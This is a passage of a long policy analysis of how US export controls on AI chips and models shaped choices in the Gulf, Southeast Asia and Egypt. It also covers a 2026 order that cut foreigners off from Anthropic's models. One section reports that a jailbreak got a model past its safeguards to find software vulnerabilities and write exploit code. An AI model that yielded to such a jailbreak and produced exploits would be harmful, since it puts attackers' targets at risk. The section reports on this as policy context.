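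The Gulf companies responded to the delay with more assurances. In October 2025 Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said he had given American officials detailed guarantees, including one that Humain would not buy Huawei equipment. "I will never do that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). Humain was only a few months old and had no Huawei equipment to remove, so it gave up much less by making this promise than G42 had by making its own.

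On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes this conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not list them. G42 said that its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern the chips and that the department had approved the system. The Next Web reported that by February 2026 G42 had built monitoring into its data centres to American specifications. None of the published conditions limited what either company could train.

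The American government also wanted investment from the UAE. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the most detailed account of these negotiations, says the department reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the country to deliver on its pledges.

These six months are some of the best evidence that the Gulf states would not readily switch to Chinese suppliers. The UAE had an agreement but had received few chips under it, and it still did not accept Huawei's offer of Ascend chips. However, the Emiratis expected to get Nvidia's chips eventually, so the episode is weaker evidence of how they would react to an indefinite refusal.

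### What arrived, and how the terms changed

The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced on 8 May 2026 that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) quotes him as saying that more were on the way, without giving a number. Microsoft had already brought some Nvidia chips into the country under licence for its own data centres.

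Two months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE into the country group that holds many of America's longstanding allies. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the UAE's government agencies, eight American companies, and G42 and its subsidiary Core42 no longer need licences for advanced chips. According to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026), the rule has no publicly stated limit on the quantity of chips. Other Emirati companies still need a licence or approval from BIS.

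The permission for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must either become American companies by then or apply again. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.

Saudi Arabia got no such status. Its access still depends on licences, and its published plans have become more modest.

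| | G42 (UAE) | Humain (Saudi Arabia) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sought | 100,000 a year | 600,000 over three years |
| Authorised in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 | Up to 35,000 |
| Known deliveries to the company | A "first batch", number unpublished | Some from December 2025, number unpublished |
| Position in late 2026 | No licence needed until April 2027 | Plans for about 27,000 more; licences still needed |

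The authorisation covered about a third of what G42 had wanted for one year and 6 per cent of Humain's three-year target. G42 said it needed far more chips (Semafor, *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more*, 2025). Just Security calculates that 35,000 chips would fill a data centre of about 100 megawatts.

By December 2026 the Abu Dhabi campus had two finished buildings for its first 200 megawatts, according to Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026). They would hold roughly 70,000 chips by Just Security's calculation. The chips may not have been installed yet, so the buildings are better evidence of what the Emiratis expect to receive than of what they have. In August another Abu Dhabi company, Aleria, was deploying 16,000 Nvidia chips, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026). Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs the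 group that Aleria belongs to.

By September 2026, Saudi Arabia's Humain was running a cloud service for Saudi government and business customers on Nvidia's B300 chips, and AMD systems were also working, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). In October it announced the plan for about 27,000 more Nvidia chips. Hancock's *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (2026) gives mid-2027 as the start of large-scale deployment. The chips would draw 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

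War, as well as export policy, slowed these projects. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, Iranian missiles and drones damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that planners were replacing the single campus with smaller sites across the country, some perhaps underground. Attributing all the missing chips to export licensing therefore overstates the effect of denial, at least since March 2026.

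### How much Chinese technology remained

Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE has cut its technological ties to China. Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, reports dozens of agreements between Chinese technology companies and Saudi or Emirati partners since 2018. The count comes from the China Tracker, a database of Chinese activity in the region kept by the US-funded Middle East Broadcasting Networks. Much of the work is in surveillance and smart cities, and some is in cloud computing. For example, Huawei agreed in 2020 to develop Arabic-language AI with Saudi Arabia, and Baidu signed partnerships on cloud computing and self-driving cars in 2023.

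The largest Chinese contract with a disclosed value is a $206 million joint venture from 2022 with SenseTime, a facial-recognition company. Humain's deal with AMD alone is worth nearly fifty times as much. This comparison somewhat overstates the American lead, because the terms of many Chinese agreements are unpublished and the AMD figure is planned spending over five years. Still, the Chinese total would have to be many times larger than the disclosed contracts suggest to rival the American one.

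The count is also weak evidence of what withholding chips changed, because it covers all agreements since 2018, both before and after the licence requirement, and may include some that have lapsed. The agreements that Lee dates are all from 2023 or earlier. The Gulf states may have signed fewer once American chips were at stake, or Lee may just have chosen older examples.

Both states hedged to a limited extent, keeping Chinese suppliers for cameras, city services and phone networks while buying their most powerful computing from American companies. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has also spoken openly about using models from China's DeepSeek, according to Fortune. Al Otaiba overstated the case when he said of American technology, "We are not hedging" (Essaid, 2026, *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*), though his claim was close to true for AI chips.

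Some of the Gulf's newer hedging involves France. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has increased its commitment to a data centre in Paris built around the French developer Mistral, and Humain also has an agreement with Mistral. Just Security interprets the Paris investment as a sign that the UAE wants options outside both the American and the Chinese ecosystems. A French data centre would probably still run on American chips, so it offers more independence in models than in hardware.

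### Did the Emiratis give way, or did Washington?

The case that denial worked rests mainly on what G42 did in 2023 and 2024. G42 had Huawei equipment and Chinese business partners. The United States made access to its chips conditional on ending those ties, and G42 removed the equipment. It then accepted monitoring and is now discussing American ownership. Over the same period, Huawei won no known order for AI chips from either country. A state that was seriously considering Chinese chips would probably have bought at least a few thousand of Huawei's Ascend chips, if only to test them.

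The opposing view is that the UAE won looser American controls without having to buy from Huawei, because American officials feared that it might. In January 2025 the UAE faced a cap on its chip imports. Eighteen months later its government could buy as many chips as Nvidia would sell it. Just Security finds no visible concession on China or Russia in exchange for the July 2026 rule, and suggests that American officials may have wanted to secure their influence with "a key swing state".

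The fear of losing customers to China featured in the American debate, but it doesn't explain the July 2026 rule very well. Saudi Arabia also trades heavily with China, its oil company uses Chinese models, and it could have turned to Huawei as easily as the UAE could. If that fear had driven the rule, one would expect Saudi Arabia to have received something similar. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) reports that neither Saudi Arabia nor Israel has the UAE's new status.

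The reasons BIS gave for the rule fit the difference between the two countries better. It cited the UAE's role in the war against Iran, its trade with the United States, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment there, and its export controls. These official reasons may be incomplete. Just Security also points to the half-billion-dollar stake that Sheikh Tahnoon bought in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the decision "corrupt", according to Il Foglio. Nobody has shown that the investment changed the policy, but it is another reason not to attribute the result to the UAE's option of turning to China.

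The UAE seems to have won better terms by bargaining, though mostly with money and military support. Its earlier concessions on Huawei helped by answering the objection that its data centres were unsafe. The two accounts are compatible to the extent that withholding chips got Chinese hardware out of G42, and the UAE then used other assets to get the restrictions lifted.

Just Security's complaint that Washington asked for very little may also be premature. If G42 has to sell a majority of its shares to Americans by April 2027, the UAE will give up control of its leading AI company, a much larger concession than replacing some servers. The sale would also make the country easier to threaten, because American owners would have to obey American orders.

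Several facts that are not public, or not yet known, would help to settle the matter:

- **What American officials said to each other.** Internal records from 2025 and 2026 would show whether they were reacting to a specific Chinese offer or to a general worry about Huawei.
- **Whether G42 keeps Huawei out when it no longer has to.** The July 2026 rule removed conditions that BIS had attached to individual licences. If Chinese equipment returned to Emirati data centres while chips were arriving freely, that would suggest that the threat of denial had been keeping it out. The April 2027 deadline makes this a weak test for now, since G42 still has to please Washington.
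- **What happens if BIS lets the permission lapse.** Huawei's Ascend 950 is better than what it offered in 2025. A large Emirati order for it after a new refusal would be the first clear evidence in the Gulf that denial pushes buyers towards China.
- **How much of the original Huawei equipment is gone.** Just Security still mentions G42's "reported ties to Huawei" when explaining American caution in 2025, well after the company had announced the change. An independent inspection would show whether the concession was as complete as both sides had an interest in claiming.

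Just Security also warned that the July rule would let Chinese companies rent chips in Emirati data centres, because BIS had banned such rentals through licences that no longer applied. The November 2026 rule on remote access appears to have closed much of that gap.

### Why other buyers may get a different result

Few governments can offer what the UAE did. It has more than a trillion dollars to invest and can power very large data centres. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use up to a quarter as much electricity as the whole country uses now. Before the war, the UAE could connect a 100-megawatt data centre in about 22 months, slightly faster than the United States, according to Just Security. American companies short of computing power therefore had their own reasons to lobby for exports to the Gulf. They would not lobby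 as hard for a country that wanted 2,000 chips for its ministries.

Both monarchies also rely on the United States for their defence. American aircraft operate from a base next to the Abu Dhabi campus, and the UAE has joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. Filling its data centres with Huawei chips would have put these ties at risk as well as its orders from Nvidia. The Gulf's restraint is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of withholding chips alone, because a state without American protection would have less reason to refuse Huawei.

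Decision-making in Abu Dhabi is also unusually concentrated. Sheikh Tahnoon is responsible for the country's security and chairs the company that needed the chips, so he was under pressure to make the concession and had the authority to order it.

Other large buyers would probably make the same choice between suppliers as the Gulf states did. A buyer that wants tens of thousands of leading chips will usually find it worth keeping Huawei out of the data centres concerned. A poorer state with a small order has less to offer Washington in exchange for better terms, and Huawei could fill an order that size.

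Even the UAE does not have secure access to US chips. Within three years it has faced a licence requirement, a cap that never took effect, a conditional authorisation and a temporary exemption. Hancock reports that in November 2026 members of Congress were trying to add new chip controls to the annual defence bill. An Emirati planner who expects to need replacement chips in 2030 still has good reason to keep talking to Huawei.

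## How have Southeast Asian and African governments answered Huawei's offers?

Unlike the Gulf states, many governments in Southeast Asia and Africa want only a few thousand AI chips, few enough for Huawei to supply. If withholding chips pushes states towards Chinese suppliers, the effect should appear there first. Yet by early December 2026 no government in either region had announced a purchase of Huawei's Ascend chips. Malaysia and Egypt had come closest, and there is no public record of the United States refusing chips to either government.

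### Malaysia and the chip that Washington warned about

On 19 May 2025 Teo Nie Ching, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, announced that the country would run a national AI system on Huawei's Ascend chips, with 3,000 units in place by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei the next day without giving a reason. The trade ministry then described the system as a private company's project.

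Six days before Teo spoke, the US export-control agency, BIS, had issued a worldwide warning against using Ascend chips, which probably explains the retraction. The project itself is harder to attribute to US limits on chip sales, because most Malaysian companies could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence. But the planning must have begun while the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped Malaysia's chip imports, was still due to take effect, so the threat of a cap may have played some part.

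Sixteen months later the Malaysian government was considering Huawei again. Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported that it was "leaning toward" Huawei for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) programme. Telekom Malaysia, a state-linked company, manages the programme, which is meant to keep sensitive government data in the country (Telecompaper, *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*). The government was considering the Ascend 910C, a chip American officials had singled out in their warning. No government has yet openly defied that warning, according to Stan's *Malaysia weighs Huawei chips for sovereign AI, Bloomberg reports* (2026).

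*Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reports that in September the Malaysian government had not chosen a supplier and the number of chips was unclear. Neither the government nor Huawei had announced a contract by early December.

The programme's official purpose is control of data, which explains the use of a data centre in Malaysia better than it explains the choice of chip. Telekom Malaysia could keep the government's data in the country just as well by using Nvidia chips there.

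Malaysia may be considering Huawei's chips because they are cheaper. One person familiar with the government's discussions said it regarded the decision as purely commercial, according to Сизов's (2026) Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg report, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*. Officials would have reason to say this even if politics mattered, because it makes the choice sound less like a challenge to Washington. Neither Huawei's price nor any offer of Chinese finance is public.

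Malaysia may also have wanted a supply that Washington could not cut off. *The US-China AI Chip War*, a Fulcrum commentary by the researcher Gerald Mako, reports that in July 2025 the Trump administration was already preparing to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and Thailand. In June 2026 the United States restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. A government planning a national system that September could reasonably expect more restrictions. Buying Ascend chips in advance would be the kind of preparation that the coercion model of Clayton and colleagues predicts. No Malaysian official has publicly given this reason, so it remains a guess based on the dates.

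Whatever the motive, this would be hedging. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa 2026) reports that Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. That was more than a third of all the investment it approved. The government's AI programme would cost less than 2 per cent of the 123.5 billion, so Malaysia could run the whole programme on Huawei chips and still depend on American ones for most of its data-centre industry.

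Choosing Huawei is also risky for Malaysia. If the United States punished the country for using Ascend chips, its private data centres would suffer most, and they are worth far more to it than the government's programme. This may be why ministers have been slow to decide.

### Diversion through Southeast Asia

Many customers of these data centres are Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips. American rules generally allowed such rentals until November 2026. American officials also suspected that some of the chips were moved elsewhere.

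In May 2026 US authorities publicly linked a Bangkok company to the alleged diversion of Nvidia servers worth billions of dollars to Chinese firms, including Alibaba. The company had ties to Thailand's national AI programme, according to Fulcrum, so the case could also affect the programme's supply of chips.

In the other large case, American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company that buys chips from Nvidia, diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies the allegations, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

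Much of the evidence concerns Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. YTL, the Malaysian company that owns the data centre, denied helping to give Chinese customers access to Nvidia chips (Tanner, *YTL denies report that its data centre gave China access*). Running chips in Johor for a Chinese customer was not necessarily illegal at the time, but shipping them on to China without a licence would have been.

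Malaysia's trade ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and was checking with customs whether they had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). Five days later the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Malaysia had not yet received evidence that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips.

Fulcrum's Mako argues that Southeast Asian governments lack the capacity to police this trade more than they lack the will. A regulator has to find out who ultimately owns a customer, but the owner may be behind several holding companies in places such as the British Virgin Islands, and the structure can change with every merger. Even the American authorities seem to have had trouble working out Megaspeed's structure. On 24 November 2026 the United States blacklisted the company and six related firms, listing three of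 them under Malaysia. The Malaysian ministry replied that only two were in the country, and Tan identifies the third as an Indonesian subsidiary.

Malaysia had tried to satisfy Washington before it faced a licence requirement. In July 2025 it began to require permits for exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country. In October 2025 it signed a trade agreement with the United States in which it promised to cooperate with American export controls and keep its companies from undermining them. The trade talks may have prompted the permit rule, but the agreement's clause came too late to have done so. In November 2026 the government was also considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

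Despite these efforts, Malaysia came under the licence requirement on 19 November. The UAE's early concessions on Huawei had not exempted it from the diffusion rule either. Malaysia's efforts may have gained it time, since the United States took 16 months to impose the requirement it had been preparing. But governments have less reason to make further concessions if they see such efforts go unrewarded.

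### The first weeks under the November 2026 rule

The new limits on chip shipments and on renting computing power to Chinese companies are a better test of how withholding technology affects states than anything earlier in the region, but there are only a few weeks of evidence so far.

Malaysia complied with the American rules. On 18 November Johari said data-centre operators should follow them, and promised to inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements. He also asked US officials to clarify how the licences would work and what the rule meant for services to third parties, according to Bernama's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, the government said it would advise operators not to host or serve any of the seven firms.

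Johari's statement does not rule out Huawei. He told operators who want American chips to obey American law, and Telekom Malaysia could still buy Ascend chips for the government. The earlier warning against Ascend would apply to that purchase, but Malaysia has not said it accepts the American interpretation of the law.

Investors expected the US AI chip rule to hurt Malaysian data-centre companies. Shares in one of them, MN Holdings, fell by as much as 19 per cent on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Samuel Tan, a property consultant, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not pulled out, and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to raise money.

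A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project went further, telling Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built. He said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance to fix the price, because the profit could exceed the penalty for not using it. The loss may therefore be smaller than it sounds, since some of that capacity may have existed only in electricity contracts.

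Nvidia may have cut supply by more than the rule requires. *Nvidia’s manufacturing partners halt server shipments to SEA*, by Tanner, describes a Financial Times report that Nvidia told manufacturers including Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. The newspaper's sources did not make clear whether the halt was temporary. If the report is right, even buyers who would have qualified for a licence have lost their supply, at least for now.

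The data centres will not necessarily fill up with Huawei's Ascend chips. Their Chinese tenants came to Southeast Asia for Nvidia chips they could not get at home, and they can buy Huawei's in China. The rule therefore takes customers away from these data centres, and Huawei cannot replace them. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are already moving money budgeted for Nvidia chips to domestic ones, according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026).

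The shift may even make it harder for Huawei to sell abroad. Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand in China, and Chinese companies that used to rent Nvidia chips in Johor will now compete for Huawei's. A Malaysian ministry that wanted Ascend chips because of the new rule could therefore have to wait longer for them, unless Beijing set some aside for export.

### Huawei's bid in Egypt

In August 2026, Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government. It proposed 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for a cloud that would train models. Another 600 chips, either from the same series or older 910Bs, would run trained models in two smaller clusters. Huawei expected to finish the work in 12 months. Together, the chips would be about as capable as a few hundred top Nvidia processors, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (Stan,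 2026).

The State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. It had little time, because Chinese President Xi Jinping was due in Cairo on 1 September. During the visit, he and President Abdel Fattah al-Sissi agreed to "expand cooperation" on AI. On 8 September, three companies signed agreements in Cairo for an AI data centre built on Nvidia technology, which the communications ministry valued at about $1 billion.

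Lee described this as the big technology deal going to Washington, but none of the three companies is American, and none belonged to the group that the State Department had been assembling. Vodafone Business, part of a British telecoms group, will provide cloud services and business customers; the African technology company Cassava will run the data centre and manage the relationship with Nvidia; and Egypt's Elsewedy Electric will build the centre and supply the power (Williams, 2026, *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*).

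The new centre does not appear to have replaced Huawei's tender. Huawei offered to build government data centres for the armed forces, surveillance and public services, including a national population database (Adeli 2026, *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*). Cassava and its partners plan to rent out computing power to customers in general. The government could become one of those customers and drop the tender, but by early December it had not announced a decision on Huawei's bid. If it awards the contract to Huawei, Egypt will be hedging.

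The 200 megawatts reported for the centre is the eventual aim, and the partners plan only 20 megawatts for the first three years. By the ratio Just Security used for the Gulf, 20 megawatts would power about 7,000 leading Nvidia chips, still more than ten times the capability of Huawei's offer. At 200 megawatts the centre could hold about 70,000 chips, but $1 billion would then come to only about $14,000 per chip, including the building. That is less than Epoch AI's guess at the price of one Ascend 950DT, a much weaker chip. The $1 billion therefore probably covers an early phase, or else much of the centre will not hold AI chips.

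According to Williams, the partners had reported no construction milestones or customer contracts as of 7 November. Egypt has had electricity shortages for years, which could delay any large data centre. The chips may also need American approval, because the United States has required licences for Egypt's country group since 2023.

That licence requirement could have made Huawei more attractive, but Washington had not publicly refused Egypt anything, and it began promoting American chips as soon as it learned of the bid. Adeli says Huawei's offer appealed mainly because it was fast, and thinks it was probably also cheaper than an American one. The 12-month schedule supports the claim about speed, but neither the price nor any financing terms are public. A government that wants computing for its army and population records might also prefer a supplier whose government is unlikely to object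 to those uses.

American and other investors have proposed further projects since the bid. Egypt's communications minister discussed a data centre and AI hub with a group of American developers led by Heka Data, according to Telecompaper's *Egypt meets Heka Data and US consortium over integrated data centre*. Later in September the ministry was preparing a memorandum with Nvidia on computing and skills, according to Whitehead's *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups* (2026). In November the American company Aedan Looking Glass and the Saudi-backed developer Magnom Properties announced a $750 million centre near Cairo, according to XOL Africa's *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital* (2026). None of these projects is known to have delivered chips yet.

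### States that were refused and states that could not pay

Elsewhere in Africa, a lack of money and electricity has limited access to chips more than American policy has. The continent has nearly 18 per cent of the world's people but only 0.6 per cent of its data-centre capacity, according to World Bank figures cited in Williams. An industry association counts 360 megawatts in operation and considers only about 5 per cent of the data centres ready for AI. Egypt's first 20 megawatts would increase the continent's capacity by more than 5 per cent. By comparison, the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi are designed for 200 megawatts.

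South Africa had to wait for AI chips even though no one refused to supply them. Cassava promised to have Nvidia chips running there by June 2025 but began installing them only in March 2026. During that time, the United States did not require a licence for ordinary South African buyers, except under the diffusion rule, which it never enforced. The same was true for Kenya and Nigeria, which were also in Cassava's original plan. If a government in one of these countries bought from Huawei, price, credit or delivery times would be a more likely reason than export controls.

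Needing a licence is also different from being refused one. Vietnam, like the Gulf states, came under the licence requirement in 2023, but the Vietnamese technology company FPT still chose Nvidia for the AI data centre it announced in 2024.

| State | American licence needed for most buyers? | Response so far | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Only since November 2026 | Considering Huawei for a government project; following US rules elsewhere | Price, or fear of a later cut-off |
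| Egypt | Since 2023; no known refusal | Nvidia-based centre agreed; Huawei's bid undecided | Speed, and perhaps price and control |
| Thailand | Only since November 2026 | Huawei approached buyers in 2025; no known purchase | Unclear |
| Singapore | Only since November 2026 | Working with US investigators | Protecting its reputation as a well-regulated hub |
| Vietnam | Since 2023 | A leading company chose Nvidia | Licensed supply was good enough |
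| South Africa | No | Waited for Nvidia chips | Late delivery by the operator |

Washington had not publicly refused American chips to any of these governments when Huawei approached them. Denial can therefore explain their interest in Huawei only if they feared a future refusal or if Washington had turned them down in private. Since November 2026, the reported halt in shipments has brought the four Southeast Asian states closer to a real denial than Egypt was.

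The Gulf states came under the licence requirement three years before Malaysia did. In that time Huawei won no known order for AI chips from the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Malaysia, but Malaysia came much closer to placing one. If withholding chips were the main reason states turn to Huawei, one would expect the Gulf states to have come closer. This comparison is weak, because the size of the Gulf states' orders and their defence ties to the United States gave them stronger reasons to refuse Huawei.

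Indonesia came under the same rule on the same day as Malaysia, but its government has so far not announced any plan to buy Ascend chips. Malaysia's interest in Huawei therefore probably owes more to its own politics and industrial policy than to a condition shared by the whole region.

### Is a Huawei offer mainly a way to get a better American one?

A government might invite Huawei to bid without wanting its chips, hoping Washington will offer something better. Egypt seems to have done this. The State Department started work on a rival bid as soon as Huawei's became known, and Egypt had an agreement for an Nvidia-based centre within two weeks.

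But Cassava had named Egypt as a future site in March 2025, when it announced its South African centre. Three companies could hardly have negotiated a $1 billion project from scratch in the 13 days between the first report of Huawei's bid and the signing. The bid probably did not create the project, though it may have hastened the agreement or encouraged the ministry to announce it with more ceremony. The planned memorandum with Nvidia is more likely to have resulted from Huawei's interest, because it came afterwards, but it is worth much less than a data centre.

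The bargaining explanation fits Malaysia poorly. In May 2025 the government disowned the Huawei announcement within a day, before the United States had offered anything in return. A government seeking better terms would have let the announcement stand for longer. In September 2026 news of talks with Huawei came from anonymous officials, and the prime minister's office did not comment. Someone may have leaked the news to put pressure on Washington, but Malaysia got no better offer, and ten weeks later BIS imposed a licence requirement, citing the risk of diversion. Nothing public suggests that the talks with Huawei caused the requirement.

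Egypt and Malaysia may have had different results because American officials had different worries about them. In Egypt, officials feared that Huawei would win its first confirmed foreign order for its best chips, which an American offer could prevent. In Malaysia, they also feared that Nvidia chips were reaching Chinese companies, and sending more chips would have made that worse. Threatening to buy from Huawei should therefore work best for a state with few Nvidia chips and few Chinese tenants in its data centres.

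Even where the threat works, the government may also have wanted Huawei's chips. An official can hope Huawei's bid will lower Nvidia's price and still be willing to sign with Huawei if it doesn't. Egypt's decision on the tender will help to distinguish the two motives. If the government drops the tender once it has firm American commitments, it probably wanted Huawei's bid mainly as leverage. If it buys the 2,008 chips while the Nvidia-based centre goes ahead, it presumably wanted a system of its own that Washington could not switch off, or one it could use in ways an American supplier would not allow.

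## Do withheld models send users to Chinese open-weight models?

Huawei has struggled to make enough chips to sell abroad, but Chinese developers can easily supply models to foreign users because anyone can copy the files. If withholding American technology pushes users towards China, it should do so faster with models than with chips. The US government unintentionally tested this in June 2026, when it cut foreigners off from the two most advanced models of Anthropic, a leading American developer. The order prompted many speeches about dependence on the United States, but usage figures show no clear move to Chinese models after it. Many users had already switched, probably mainly because of price.

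### What a download secures

A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters. Once a developer publishes the file, users can copy it for almost nothing, whereas a chip has to be manufactured and installed and can work in only one place at a time.

Running the model still takes chips. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, about the combined memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Serving many users at once takes more chips. A ministry with a small data centre could manage that, but most small companies would have to rent the computing power. Downloading a model is therefore quite a cheap way for a state to protect itself if it already has chips, but much less useful if it doesn't.

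A downloaded model also does not improve over time. Its user cannot lose it, but still depends on a foreign developer for newer versions.

Many people use Chinese models in ways that leave them exposed to a cut-off. People who use DeepSeek on its own servers can lose access as suddenly as customers of an American company, and those who use it through an American cloud provider are still subject to American law. A high Chinese share of usage therefore doesn't mean that users have protected themselves against losing access.

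Open-weight models give every state better alternatives, because factory output doesn't limit how many copies a refused buyer can have. For routine office work, the best free model may be nearly as good as a withheld one, so a threat to withhold the better one has little force. For finding security flaws in software, the gap was much wider in the summer of 2026, so losing access could do more harm.

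### The order of 12 June

Anthropic first gave outsiders access to a Mythos model in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) puts their number at 200, across 15 countries. On 9 June the company released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which were the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale.

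Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

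On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign staff and Anthropic's. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was then still limited to American organisations, while Anthropic discussed access for foreign partners with the government.

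Foreign customers had Fable for three days and then lost it for less than three weeks. Few can have come to depend on it, so the episode shows little about how users would respond if they were denied a model for a long time.

They had little warning. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary reporting system for advanced models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). The Commerce Department's order treated remote access as an export, which the department had long said it was not, and Mayer Brown could find no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If the department's view of the law is right, it could impose the same requirement on any model that runs on an American company's servers.

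### What the government feared

The department did not explain its security concern in the letter. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. American officials feared that hostile governments or criminals could use a jailbreak in the same way.

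Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. The company argued that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law.

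The company later tested the claim about other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot. If the tests are right, the government withdrew Fable from foreigners over an ability that was also available to them in a Chinese model.

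Anthropic had an interest in that result, and the government's fear was not unreasonable. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A jailbreak that removed all of Fable's safeguards would have given any customer those abilities. Nobody had found one, but officials may have wanted to stop sales before somebody did.

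Anthropic got Fable back by training a new filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. But foreign governments could do nothing to regain access, because Washington had asked nothing of them. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) calls it plausible that American officials wanted Fable off the market for everyone and used export controls as a convenient tool. In support of this, a Politico report cited by Bove says the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

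The order therefore denied foreigners access outright, which is the kind of denial most likely to send them elsewhere. OpenAI soon stopped looking like a much safer choice, because on 26 June it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

### Speeches, product launches and budgets

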